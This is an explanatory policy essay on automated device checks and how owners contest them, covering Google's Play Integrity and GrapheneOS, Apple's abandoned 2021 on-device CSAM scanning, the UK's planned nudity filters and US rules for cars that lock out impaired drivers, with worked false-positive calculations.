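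These requirements date from May 2025. Google estimated in *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* that the requirements would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%, mostly, it seems, because many phones lacked a recent update. Owners can install an update if one is available, but if the manufacturer has stopped issuing them, the only recourse may be a new phone. Google changed the verdicts without requiring any work from app developers, so a phone could lose access to an app that had not changed. Microsoft delayed the stricter rule until 30 September 2025 in Intune, its service for managing company phones.

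Each bank decides how to respond to a verdict. Google suggests requiring extra verification on less trusted phones, so a bank could let an uncertified phone show a balance but require a code from a card reader for transfers. The bank can also ask Google whether another app on the phone can view the screen or control the device, a more direct sign of a remote-control scam. But banking apps often block rooted phones and modified versions of Android outright, according to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*.

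Google says apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Developers who adopt the service may also take other precautions, so the figure doesn't isolate the service's effect. It also doesn't measure how many of the rejected phones were safe.

### A secure system without a certificate

GrapheneOS can't get the device or strong label because Google hasn't certified it. The project complains that Play Integrity bans it "despite it being far more secure than anything they permit". That is the project's assessment of its own product, but Google's published rules support a narrower version of the complaint. The device label doesn't require a recent security update, so a certified phone with years of unfixed flaws can receive a label that is unavailable to a fully updated phone with GrapheneOS and a locked bootloader.

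In the terms used earlier for false positives, the bank measures too few features. It treats a GrapheneOS phone like one its owner has rooted carelessly, although it could use the phone's hardware to tell them apart. If few uncertified phones are safe, refusing them all may be epistemically correct, but refusing the safe ones is still normatively incorrect.

The problem extends beyond banks. *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), an article on the volunteer-edited Consumer Rights Wiki, describes car owners whose Volkswagen app stopped working on GrapheneOS that year. Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app relied on "certified Android standards". The wiki also reports a request in February 2025 to remove Play Integrity from the Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet. People who need a government document can't switch to another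 issuer the way they can switch banks.

Google generally answers that Play Integrity "does not block access to any functionality itself", because developers choose how to act on its signals. It says that certified phones have passed hundreds of compatibility tests and follow Android's security model, and that it can't vouch for the security of other phones. This describes the service fairly, but Google decides which systems can earn the labels, and Volkswagen's reply shows how a developer can rely on that decision without examining GrapheneOS. An excluded owner who complains to either company may hear that the other is responsible.

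GrapheneOS proposes that developers use Android's hardware attestation directly. The phone reports that its system is "SelfSigned" and gives a fingerprint of the key, which a bank compares with a list that GrapheneOS publishes. The bank then knows that the phone runs an unaltered copy of GrapheneOS, and can check how recent its updates are. However, the bank must decide whether to trust the project, write the verification code correctly and add a new key for each new phone model. This work may be hard to justify for a small number of customers, and the bank can avoid it by relying on Google's certification.

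A group of European companies has proposed sharing the work of certifying devices. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM* reports that their scheme, UnifiedAttestation, would be an open-source alternative to Google's checks. Its backers include Volla, Murena, Apostrophy and Iodé, which supply Google-free versions of Android (Johannsen, 2026, *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment*). GrapheneOS has refused to join, objecting that these companies would gain a veto over which apps work on its system. Any shared certifier would have some power of this kind, but each would have less if banks accepted several.

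### Letting the owner choose the answer

In *Trusted Computing*, Seth Schoen (2003) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, proposed a more radical remedy. The computer industry was then planning to add attestation hardware to PCs. At the time, some banks required Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by making another browser identify itself as Internet Explorer. Schoen warned that attestation would make such disguises impossible and let any company with enough market power dictate its customers' software, even without a security reason.

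Under his "Owner Override", an owner physically at the computer could make the hardware sign a statement describing whatever software the owner chose. On a modern phone, that would let a GrapheneOS user report that the phone was running a certified Android system. A virus couldn't use the override because it couldn't prove physical presence, so the bank would still learn about changes made without the owner's knowledge. An employer that owned its staff's computers would hold the override credentials and could still enforce its rules.

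Schoen acknowledged that with the override, game companies couldn't use attestation to stop cheating, researchers couldn't rely on calculations done on strangers' PCs, and services would find it harder to protect people from their own mistakes. He thought the gain in control outweighed these losses. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post on CITP's technology policy blog at Princeton, agreed that the override would preserve most of the security benefits.

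The main objection is that the bank could no longer trust the statement in the cases where the owner is the suspect:

| Person logging in | Ordinary attestation | With Owner Override |
|---|---|---|
| Customer whose system a virus has altered | The bank can detect the change | The bank can detect the change |
| Customer who chose GrapheneOS | The bank can refuse | The bank can't tell |
| Criminal with a stolen password and a modified phone | The bank can refuse | The bank can't tell |
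| Customer whom a scammer has coached into altering the phone and using the override | The bank can refuse | The bank can't tell |

The GrapheneOS customer and the criminal have both deliberately changed the software on their own phones, so an override that hides one change also hides the other. The blog of HTTP Toolkit, a tool for web developers, similarly argues that no system its users can fully modify could ever pass the kind of attestation these schemes intend.

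The bank could recover some of its protection by checking which phone a customer is using instead of what software it runs. GrapheneOS's guide describes pinning, in which a service pairs an account with a key in one device. A criminal with only a stolen password could not log in from another phone. The weak point would be the first pairing, when the bank would need strong evidence, such as an identity check at a branch, that the phone belonged to the customer.

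Owner Override would also have to be in nearly all hardware. If only some phones had it, a bank could accept only the others.

### Unlocking the phone without hiding it

Owners of Pixels and some other phones can already unlock the bootloader and install a different operating system. Someone must normally confirm the unlock with the phone's buttons, which malware can't press. The phone then erases its data, so a thief gets an empty phone. A scam victim who reads that every photo and message will be erased has a strong reason to stop, while an owner who planned the change can make a backup first. The erasure therefore probably separates the two better than a series of warnings that both can click through.

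On a Pixel, the owner can then relock the bootloader with the new system's key, so that the phone starts only unaltered copies of that system. Many PCs let the owner add a signing key to Secure Boot through a menu shown before the operating system starts. Adding a key also requires someone at the keyboard, but it doesn't normally erase the disk, so the owner has to rely on encryption to keep a thief from reading the files.

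These overrides let the owner choose what runs on the device, but the hardware still reports it truthfully. A bank can still refuse the phone, so an owner who uses an override risks losing access to services. Schoen's override would have removed that risk by letting the owner falsify the report, but the bank could then not have relied on it.

The phone's maker can also withdraw the option to unlock the bootloader. GrapheneOS alleged in November 2026 that Google was using its licensing terms to pressure phone makers that might work with the project, and predicted that Google would lock the bootloaders of its own Pixels. Simons (2026) reported these claims in *GrapheneOS claims Google is now waging war against it* and asked Google for comment.

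### Leaving some requests unanswered

In 2023, Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request attestation from a visitor's browser. According to EFF's *WEI?*, Google said this would reduce advertising fraud, while EFF expected some sites to block everyone without an approved browser and operating system. In *Intent to Prototype*, a discussion among browser developers, Google engineer Ben Wiser (2023) shared the concern about giving sites too much power. He suggested a different safeguard, a "holdback" that would make only some traffic attestable so that sites couldn't insist on attestation.

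In a comment reposted as *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*, a Google employee wrote that the browser would deliberately omit the attestation in perhaps 5% or 10% of cases. The site would then get the same result as if the device didn't support attestation.

Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors use unsupported systems. Without a holdback, the shop loses that 2% if it refuses everyone who lacks an attestation, and it may well accept the loss. With a 10% holdback, a tenth of the other 98% also lack an attestation, so the shop loses 11.8% in total. With a 5% holdback, it loses 6.9%. These larger losses give the shop a good reason to offer another way in, such as a code sent by text message, which the original 2% can also use.

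Once a browser omitted attestation for a visitor, it would have to keep doing so for some time. If it chose at random for every request, a site could ask three times, and under a 10% holdback only one in a thousand visitors with supported devices would fail all three.

The holdback would have protected minority users without letting anybody sign a false statement, but attackers could also have used the alternative way in, simply by having their bots send no attestation. A site could still have used the attested traffic to estimate how much of its advertising audience was genuine. But attestation would have done little to help a bank stop a single fraudulent transfer unless the alternative check was equally strong.

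HTTP Toolkit doubted that holdbacks would survive business pressure. A site that wanted strict enforcement would have reason to lobby for a smaller percentage, and if Google reduced it to 0.5%, the shop in the example would lose only about 2.5% of its visitors. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the design of the internet, warned that adding attestation to open systems could make the internet significantly less open. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), so the holdback was never tested on the public web.

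### Whom an excluded owner can ask

The app maker is the best party to contact first, because it can allow an excluded phone without anyone else's permission. It could accept GrapheneOS's keys or offer uncertified phones a login with extra checks. *App compatibility with GrapheneOS*, a guide on the project's forum, points users to a letter they can send to a bank, but acknowledges that the effort may seem hopeless. A useful letter would identify the verdict that the phone fails and explain how the bank could verify the system through hardware attestation. This would give the bank's security staff something to test, unlike a complaint that the app doesn't work.

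Google can help when a phone that should be certified fails the check. The Play Store's settings show the phone's Play Protect certification, with a button that refreshes the status and shows what needs fixing. The button can't certify a system that Google has never approved. The GrapheneOS project would have to seek certification, but it has rejected the current terms, saying it won't give Google a veto over its privacy features or updates.

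A regulator could change the rule for everyone, though slowly. GrapheneOS says it has spent several years asking regulators to act against Play Integrity, and in November 2026 it said it wanted to take its competition complaint to the US Justice Department. In June 2026 the Free Software Foundation Europe asked the European Commission to make sure that access to Android's functions doesn't depend on a contract or account with Google. Chip.pl's *UE znów dostała skargę na Google. Poszło o AI i Androida* (2026) describes that submission as being about developer verification and preinstalled AI models, so it would help with attestation only indirectly.

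Google's earlier competition case in Europe indicates how long the delay could be. The Commission fined the company in 2018 over its contracts with Android phone makers, and the EU's highest court upheld a fine of €4.125 billion on 2 July 2026, according to Clubic's *GrapheneOS accuse Google de menacer les fabricants de smartphones*. Few phones would still receive security updates after eight years.

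## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the phone

Remote attestation gives a server information about a phone's software. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would also give its servers information about some of the owner's photos. Before uploading a photo to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library, an iPhone or iPad would compare it with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If an account had enough matches and a human reviewer confirmed them, Apple would disable the account and report its user. Apple planned to start in the United States, but abandoned the system in December 2022 without launching it.

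### From a photo to a report

The check relied on NeuralHash, a program that computes a hash of a photo. Unlike the hashes that identify app files, this one should stay the same after someone crops or resizes the photo or turns it black and white, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021).

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and described how it works. A neural network first turns the photo into a list z of 128 numbers that represent its visual features. The program then combines z with 96 fixed lists of weights, b₁ to b₉₆, and keeps only the sign of each result:

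bit i of the hash = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Two versions of the same photo have nearly the same z, so they usually produce the same 96 bits.

Apple said NeuralHash was "not an ML classifier". It had indeed never learned what abuse looks like, only whether two pictures are versions of the same one. But the hash still came from a trained model. Fixed rules governed the steps that followed, up to the human review:

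1. The phone compares the photo's hash with an encrypted list of hashes that comes with the operating system. It does this through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone and hides non-matching photos from Apple.
2. The phone puts the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
3. Apple's server can open the vouchers of matching photos only after the account passes a threshold, initially about 30 matches.
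4. The server checks the low-resolution copies with a second, independent hash.
5. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, the employee disables the account and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police.

The threshold was part of the cryptography, so Apple's staff couldn't simply ignore it. Each matching voucher would contain one share of a secret that the server needed to open the vouchers. The shares are like points on a curve. A straight line takes two points to determine, because infinitely many lines pass through one, and a more complicated curve can require 30. The phone would also add some fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches below the threshold, or even distinguish someone with five matching photos from someone with none.

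### Review before the penalty, appeal after it

When a phone blocks an app, the developer has to appeal while the block is in force, because malware could do its damage during a review. Apple had more time to review a matching photo, because the list contained only images that child-safety organisations already knew, and a short delay would not have made any device less secure. A mistake would also have been much harder to undo, since Apple can restore an account but can't reverse the effects of a report to the police. These are both reasons to have a person check a match before Apple acts on it, and the threshold made that practical by keeping the number of cases small.

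Asking users for their side before penalizing them would have given guilty users time to destroy evidence elsewhere. Apple therefore let users appeal only afterwards, by asking it to reinstate an account they felt it had flagged by mistake. In its paper, Apple gave no deadline for a reply and didn't promise a different reviewer.

Users would also have had little information with which to contest a decision, because the cryptography kept them from learning whether any photo had matched or which images were on the list. Apple wanted to protect the list from malicious use. If people could test photos against it, offenders could find out which of their images the authorities knew about and alter those until they no longer matched. The cryptographer Bellare agreed that users should not learn what the list contained in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, an opinion that Apple commissioned.

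That is a good reason to hide the list from users in general, but a weaker reason for withholding all evidence from someone Apple has already reported. An independent reviewer could have examined the matching photos and the account's login records without telling the user which photos had matched. Apple's first reviewer only had to decide whether the images showed abuse. If someone else had broken into the user's account, the appeal would need to decide who had put the images there, so the login records would matter.

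Users couldn't override a match, but they could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos, since the phone then wouldn't hash any photos. This gave people who objected to scanning a simple way to opt out, though offenders could have used it too.

### What one in a trillion assumes

Apple promised that it would wrongly flag fewer than one in a trillion accounts a year, even before human review. In its security review, Apple (2021) said it had compared 100 million harmless photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. Apple called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one.

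Suppose a library has n = 100,000 photos and each has a chance p = 10⁻⁶ of a false match, independently of the others. The expected number of false matches is λ = np = 0.1. The probability of exactly k false matches is then approximately

e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

For k = 30 this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³, and higher values of k add almost nothing. A threshold of eight matches would have been enough to meet Apple's promise for this library. With a threshold of 30, the promise holds for a library of nearly six million photos, which fits Apple's statement that it assumed every library was larger than the largest real one. The drawback of the extra margin is that someone with 25 known abuse images would go undetected.

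Random, unrelated errors were therefore not a realistic danger. But real libraries often contain similar photos, and the calculation doesn't account for the related errors these can cause. A parent may take 30 almost identical pictures of a child at a swimming pool. NeuralHash should give them the same hash, so if one falsely matches, they may all match. If a billion libraries each contained one such series, about 1,000 accounts would pass the threshold at Apple's assumed error rate, and 30 at the measured rate. Apple doesn't explain in either paper whether several photos with the same hash would count as one match. The second hash and the reviewer would probably catch most of these mistakes, but the first promise of one in a trillion would no longer hold.

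People can also cause false matches on purpose. Struppek and colleagues slightly altered harmless images so that their hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. They succeeded with about 90% of 10,000 test images, using the hashes of dog photos in place of Apple's hidden list. Some altered images had visible patches of colour, while others looked almost unchanged. They also found that small changes could prevent a match, and concluded that the technology wasn't ready for scanning on people's devices.

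Apple had prepared for such false matches. The second hash ran on its servers, so outsiders couldn't extract it from a Mac and study it, and a reviewer who saw a picture of a protest march would not report it as abuse. An attacker could still have flooded the reviewers with harmless images. Planting real abuse images in someone's library would have been more dangerous, because both hashes would have matched and the reviewer would have confirmed the abuse, leaving the victim with only the appeal.

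A government might also try to add other images to the list, such as photos popular with its critics. Apple couldn't check the list against the originals, because in the United States NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold them. It planned these safeguards instead:

- It would use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted independently.
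- Every device would carry the same list, and users could compare its fingerprint with one that Apple published.
- Reviewers would report only images that showed child abuse, whatever had matched.

Secretly turning the system against dissidents would therefore have required tampering with lists in two countries and coercing Apple's reviewers. These safeguards would have done much less against a law that openly ordered Apple to search for something else.

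### The objections and the withdrawal

Many critics worried more about such a law than about false matches. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other security experts argued that scanning on personal devices creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, while its help to the police is "at best problematic". They expected strong pressure to extend any such system to other content, and rejected the idea that running part of the check on the phone makes it safer.

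Apple replied that it would learn nothing about photos that didn't match, and that it would refuse any request to add other kinds of images. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, the requirement for lists from several countries and the public threshold of 30 came after the first wave of criticism. These changes dealt well with secret misuse, but a company can keep a promise to refuse only if it is able to disobey the government of a country where it wants to sell phones.

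EFF delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, and Apple postponed the system in September 2021. When it cancelled the plan in December 2022, it said, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." Sarah Gardner, who leads the child-safety group Heat Initiative, later asked Apple to explain its decision, writing that the plan had positioned the company as a global leader in user privacy. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* reports that Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote in a reply dated 31 August 2023 that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". Apple had thus accepted much of the argument it had tried to answer two years earlier.

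### A father's medical photos

Google's treatment of a father in San Francisco shows what can happen when both the review and the appeal fail. The New York Times identified him only as Mark, in an article that Boston.com republished as *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). In February 2021, his son's penis was swollen and painful, and Mark photographed it with his Android phone to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment the next morning.

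Google's system, which ran on its servers, flagged the photos as abuse. Google disabled Mark's account, and he lost his emails, contacts, photos and Google phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. The police investigated and found that "no crime" had occurred. Mark sent Google the police document, but the company refused to restore his account. EFF reports that police in Houston cleared a second father in a similar case, and that Google still refused to restore Mark's account after the New York Times contacted it. Publicity did not help Mark as it had helped WireGuard's developer, who got his account back within a day.

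Apple's system would almost certainly not have flagged these photos, because they were too new to be on a list of known images and there were too few of them to reach the threshold. Google was looking for abuse that nobody had reported before, which can't be found by matching photos against a list. That could help a child who is being abused now, but it requires a classifier that analyzes what a picture shows, and a medical photo may have much the same visual features as a criminal one.

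A human reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this problem. EFF says Google's employees looked through Mark's whole collection of family photos, and it blames the human review as well as the algorithm. An employee couldn't tell from the photos alone that a nurse had asked for them. By the time of the appeal, Google had much better evidence from the police. Google could reasonably set stricter rules than the criminal law, but the published accounts don't explain why a medical photo should break them. Mark had evidence and could submit it, but no known standard obliged Google to reverse its decision.

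### Nudity filters that stay on the phone

Apple also announced a second system, Communication Safety, which it kept after dropping the photo scanning. Communication Safety uses a trained classifier on the phone to recognise nudity in pictures that a child sends or receives. It doesn't compare the pictures with a list or report anything to Apple or the police. In the 2021 design, a parent had to turn it on, and no one could enable it for an adult's account.

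The phone warned the child twice before showing or sending such a picture, and the child could continue after each warning. Parents of children under 13 could choose to receive a notification if the child continued past both warnings. The notification didn't include the picture, but the child's phone kept it, so the parent could check whether the classifier had been wrong. Teenagers from 13 to 17 could turn the filter off.

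A false positive in this system delays a child by a few seconds or, at worst, leads to an awkward conversation with a parent, who can look at the picture and see that the classifier was wrong, so a less accurate classifier is acceptable. But a child under threat from an abuser can also tap through both warnings, much as a fraud victim can tap through a phone's security settings.

According to PhoneArena's *Proposal would force Apple and Google to block explicit images*, iOS 26.1 later extended the filters to users aged 13 to 17 in Messages, FaceTime and AirDrop, but older teenagers could still view a blocked picture after a warning. In 2026 Apple also tied the filters to age checks in the operating system.

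### British plans to remove the override

The British government wants to remove the child's override. In December 2025 it published a plan to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, and at first it relied on companies to cooperate. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to propose stronger protections. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary, Nandy (2026), told Parliament on 8 September that the companies had made progress, including work on blocking nude pictures instead of blurring them. But she found their proposals inadequate and promised a law.

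The next day, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport set out the government's principles in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026). The filters would be on by default and would cover the camera and third-party apps. Only adults who had passed an age check could take, view or send nude images.

| Design | Who turns the filter on | How the user can get past it |
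|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 design, under 13 | A parent | Continue after two warnings; the parent may get a notification |
| Apple's 2021 design, 13 to 17 | A parent | Continue after two warnings, or turn the filter off |
| British principles, under 18 | On by default | No permitted way |
| British principles, adults | On by default | Prove their age |

Two kinds of mistake would need a remedy. The age check might reject an adult, who could try another form of proof if the law required companies to offer one. The filter might also block a child's harmless picture, such as a beach photo, or one that a doctor had asked for. The published principles include no exception or appeal for either picture. A parent with a verified phone could photograph a rash for the doctor, but a 17-year-old who wanted to see a doctor privately could not take the same picture.

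The case for the law rests on a serious problem, though Nandy overstated one figure. She told Parliament that children had made 91% of the images. According to the government's press release, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found that 91% of the abuse reports it recorded in 2024 contained some self-generated content. One report can contain many images, so this figure does not measure the share of images that children made. Even so, an override that a groomer can talk a child into using gives weak protection against this kind of abuse.

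Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, called protecting children a "noble goal" but objected to digital identity checks and surveillance software, according to The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids' devices* (2026). It is unclear how well a camera could prevent someone from taking a nude picture, because existing filters detect nudity only after the picture has been taken. On 10 November the law was still in preparation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026).

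Campaigners now want to go further and block abuse images on every phone, tablet and laptop sold in Britain, including adults' devices. LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that 73% of the abuse material it analysed in 2025 was not self-generated and probably came from adults' devices. A filter on children's phones wouldn't stop adults from making or viewing that material. *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (Lynch, 1 December 2026) reports that Nandy, when asked about the idea, said the government was "actively looking at" it.

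This would revive part of Apple's abandoned plan, but the device would block images instead of reporting them. A user wrongly flagged would lose access to one picture, rather than lose an account and face a police investigation. Mistakes could still be common if the filter used a classifier to find new images. If British devices displayed five billion pictures a day, and the classifier wrongly blocked one harmless picture in a million, it would block 5,000 harmless pictures daily. Checking pictures against a list of known images would cause far fewer errors but would miss new images.

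A visible block would also remove the secrecy that Apple built into its design, because users would know which picture the phone had blocked. An honest user could then ask someone to review it, but an offender could use the phone to test which images the filter recognised.

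## Cars that would stop an impaired driver

Section 24220 of the US Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator, to require new cars to detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. President Biden signed the act on 15 November 2021, but NHTSA has not yet written the rule, so no driver has faced a lockout under it.

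### What the law requires

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, describes the two methods the law allows, which a car could use separately or together. The car could monitor how someone drives to identify whether they may be impaired, or detect whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration (BAC) has reached the legal limit, which is 0.08 grams per decilitre in every state except Utah, where it is 0.05.

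Detection must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean without direct action by the people in the car. That rules out a breathalyser that the driver has to blow into. The car must then "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation", so a car that wouldn't start would comply, and presumably so would one that could only be driven slowly. Mondaq's *The Government Mandated “Kill Switch” Coming To A Vehicle Near You* (2026) explains that the car's own software would make the decision and that no federal agency could log in and disable the car, though some critics call this a government "kill switch".

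NHTSA can issue the rule only if it is practicable, objective and meets a need for safety. Its *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that began the rulemaking, cites a court decision under which a system can hardly be practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". The rule could therefore be unlawful if the technology often mistook sober drivers for impaired ones.

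### What a car can mistake for drunkenness

NHTSA and a car industry group have been developing two alcohol sensors since 2008. The breath sensor draws in air and measures how much infrared light the alcohol and carbon dioxide in it absorb. The carbon dioxide level shows how diluted the breath is, and so how far it has travelled, which helps distinguish the driver's breath from a passenger's. The touch sensor, in the steering wheel or start button, shines near-infrared light into the skin and estimates the alcohol in the blood from the light that returns. With either sensor, the car would not move if the reading was above a fixed limit.

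Camera systems infer impairment from the driver's eyes and face, often together with steering and lane position. They generally rely on trained models, and most systems on the market detect drowsiness or inattention instead of alcohol impairment.

| Method | What could cause a wrong lockout | What could let a drunk driver through |
|---|---|---|
| Breath sensor | Mouthwash, vaping, hand sanitiser, alcohol spilled on clothes | A sober passenger breathes towards the sensor |
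| Touch sensor | Gloves, if the car won't move without a reading | A sober passenger touches the sensor |
| Camera and driving data | Drowsiness, stress, some medical conditions | Sunglasses, a covered camera, or driver assistance that hides weaving |

Researchers working for NHTSA used a driving simulator at the University of Iowa to test separate algorithms for detecting alcohol impairment, drowsiness and distraction. The algorithms generally identified the right kind of impairment, but in rare cases they classified drowsy drivers who had been given no alcohol as drunk. Adjusting the alcohol algorithm to each driver improved it, but NHTSA sees substantial difficulties in doing that for every driver.

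Whether stopping a drowsy driver is a mistake depends on what the rule forbids. NHTSA reads "impairment" in the law as covering more than alcohol, so a driver who proved they were sober might still lose an appeal. A BAC limit is clearer, but alcohol can affect people's driving even below the limit. In 2020, 2,041 people died in alcohol-related crashes in which a driver had a BAC between 0.01 and 0.07. NHTSA worries that such drivers might think they are safe to drive because the car starts.

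NHTSA has suggested two ways to reduce false positives. A car that detected a trace of alcohol in the air could watch the driver more closely and act only if the driving also looked impaired. Or the rule could start with a BAC limit of 0.15, where sensors may be more accurate, and move to 0.08 later. The higher limit would still cover much of the danger, because nearly two-thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve a BAC of at least 0.15.

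### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

In its February 2026 report, NHTSA concluded that no available technology was accurate enough. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver has reached the 0.08 blood alcohol limit, and the error rate of current technology around that limit is "unacceptably high". Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. It knew of no technology that was claimed to come close to that accuracy.

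NHTSA's inputs give a larger number, since an error rate of 0.1% on 227 billion trips is 227 million errors. NHTSA doesn't show how it reached its range, which would fit an accuracy between 99.99% and 99.999%. It may have assumed that errors would mostly affect drivers near the limit. If only 1% to 10% of trips carried a risk of error, 99.9% accuracy on those trips would produce 2.3 to 23 million errors.

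Applying the precision formula requires a base rate. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, and the system was right 99.9% of the time for both impaired and sober drivers, the annual results would be:

| Trips | Total | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 127 million | 126.9 million | 0.1 million |
| Sober | 226.87 billion | 226.9 million | 226.65 billion |

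About 64% of the lockouts would affect sober drivers. The true figure could differ substantially, because an episode isn't necessarily one trip and the two estimates come from different sources. If each episode involved two trips, the sober share would fall to 47%.

A sober driver who makes three trips a day would, on average, be wrongly locked out about once a year. For nine in ten lockouts to be correct, the system could stop only about 1 in 16,000 sober trips, which would still mean 14 million wrong lockouts a year. The errors would probably fall unevenly. A driver whose medical condition looks like drunkenness on camera might be locked out every week, while most people never would be.

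### Getting out of a wrong lockout

Section 24220 provides for no override, retest or appeal. Newsmax's *Brace for Government 'Kill Switch' in Your Next Car* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that a driver would have no guaranteed way to end a lockout. That is true of the statute, but NHTSA could still provide one in the rule.

In its 2024 notice, NHTSA raised the subject only as questions to the public. It described a drinker stranded late at night and a camper who has been drinking and must escape a wildfire. It asked whether cars should have an emergency override, whether to limit the car's speed during an override, and how to prevent routine use. It also asked whether and when to allow retests, and whether the car should record them. None of its numbered questions concerned appeals. NHTSA received more than 3,000 separate comments, but its 2026 report doesn't describe the proposals about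 overrides or discuss retests or appeals.

An appeal that takes days can't help a stranded driver. When Google clears an Android app after a month, the user can still install it, but a nurse who missed a night shift can't work it later. Evidence is also lost, because by the next morning a blood test can no longer easily show whether someone was sober at eleven the night before. An appeal would still be useful when a sensor is faulty or the system repeatedly misjudges a driver, because a correction would prevent later lockouts.

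A retest can correct a wrong lockout within minutes. A second test at 99.9% accuracy would cut the 227 million wrong lockouts to about 227,000 if the errors in the two tests were independent. But many causes of error would persist: alcohol from mouthwash fades quickly, while a soaked coat or a tired face will probably produce the same result ten minutes later. If half the errors persisted, about 113 million sober trips a year would still end in a lockout.

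A different kind of test would therefore be better than a repeat of the first. The law's definition requires passive detection, but it doesn't appear to forbid an active test afterwards. The same research programme already has a breath sensor for vehicle fleets, which requires a deliberate puff and detects a BAC above 0.02. A driver wrongly flagged as drunk by a camera could blow into it and leave. The sensor would only have to identify people with almost no alcohol in their blood, so it wouldn't need to be accurate at 0.08, where current sensors perform poorly. But someone who had drunk one glass of wine and was within the legal limit might still fail.

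An unrestricted override would be hard to justify. NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes at about $165 billion for 2023, or roughly $1,300 for each of the 127 million episodes. If a wrongly blocked trip is worth $50 to a sober driver, the override would pass the earlier test only if sober drivers were at least about 15 times as likely as impaired ones to use it. That seems unlikely, since both want to get home and alcohol impairs the drinker's judgement about whether to drive.

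If limiting the car's speed cut the expected harm by 90% and the value of the trip to $30, the required ratio would fall to about 2.4. These reductions are hypothetical, but they show why NHTSA's question about speed matters. In a wildfire, the trip could save a life, and even a drunk driver might be safer leaving. The car can't easily confirm that there is a fire, but an emergency operator who knew its location could. If the phone network failed, a driver in a remote area would need another way to leave.

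Having people review every lockout would take much more work. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be almost a million lockouts a day. Spending five minutes on each would require about 10,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A reviewer watching a video of a tired driver also might do no better than the software.

Owners could also disable the system themselves. Federal law doesn't prohibit this, though it bars manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling required safety equipment. State law may restrict owners from driving the altered car. As with Smart App Control, an owner trying to get around one mistake might remove the protection altogether. A quick retest could save lives if it persuaded sober owners to leave the system on, since a relative or later buyer might one day drive the car drunk.

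### Stopping a car that is already moving

If a car wrongly refuses to start, it stays parked and the driver loses a trip. If it wrongly stops on a motorway, other traffic may hit it. Letting the trip continue is no safer choice if the driver really is drunk. NHTSA discusses several responses:

- A warning may persuade a drowsy driver to take a break, but a drunk driver may ignore it or drive more dangerously.
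- A "limp home" mode lowers the car's speed and can keep a long distance from the vehicle ahead. It reduces the force of a crash but leaves the impaired person driving.
- Stopping in the lane removes the driver's control but creates an obstacle, and the driver may get out and walk into traffic.
- Pulling over to the shoulder avoids some of that danger. The car must be able to see vehicles beside and behind it and change lanes by itself.

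The timing also affects which technology a car can use. Breath and touch sensors could take a reading before the car moves. Systems that rely on weaving or erratic speed need to observe some driving first. They are also the most likely to confuse drunkenness with tiredness, and they would often have to act when a mistake was most dangerous. A check only at the start would miss a driver whose BAC passes the limit during the trip, which may happen especially if they drink on the way.

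One possible compromise is to keep a parked car from moving if there is strong evidence of alcohol, but to warn the driver and gradually slow the car if the driver shows signs of impairment on the road. The car could then require an alcohol test before its next start.

### How interlocks treat convicted drivers

Many American drivers already have ignition interlocks, which measure alcohol in the driver's breath when the driver blows into them and usually keep the car from starting if the reading is above 0.02. Courts and licensing authorities order the devices for people convicted of drunk driving, typically as a condition of probation. According to NHTSA, 44 states require them for repeat offenders, offenders with a high BAC, or all offenders.

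| | Ignition interlock | Section 24220 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | People convicted of drunk driving | Buyers of new cars |
| First test | A deliberate breath | Passive detection |
| Retest | Usually allowed after a short wait | NHTSA hasn't decided |
| Record of results | Goes to the authority supervising the driver | NHTSA hasn't decided |
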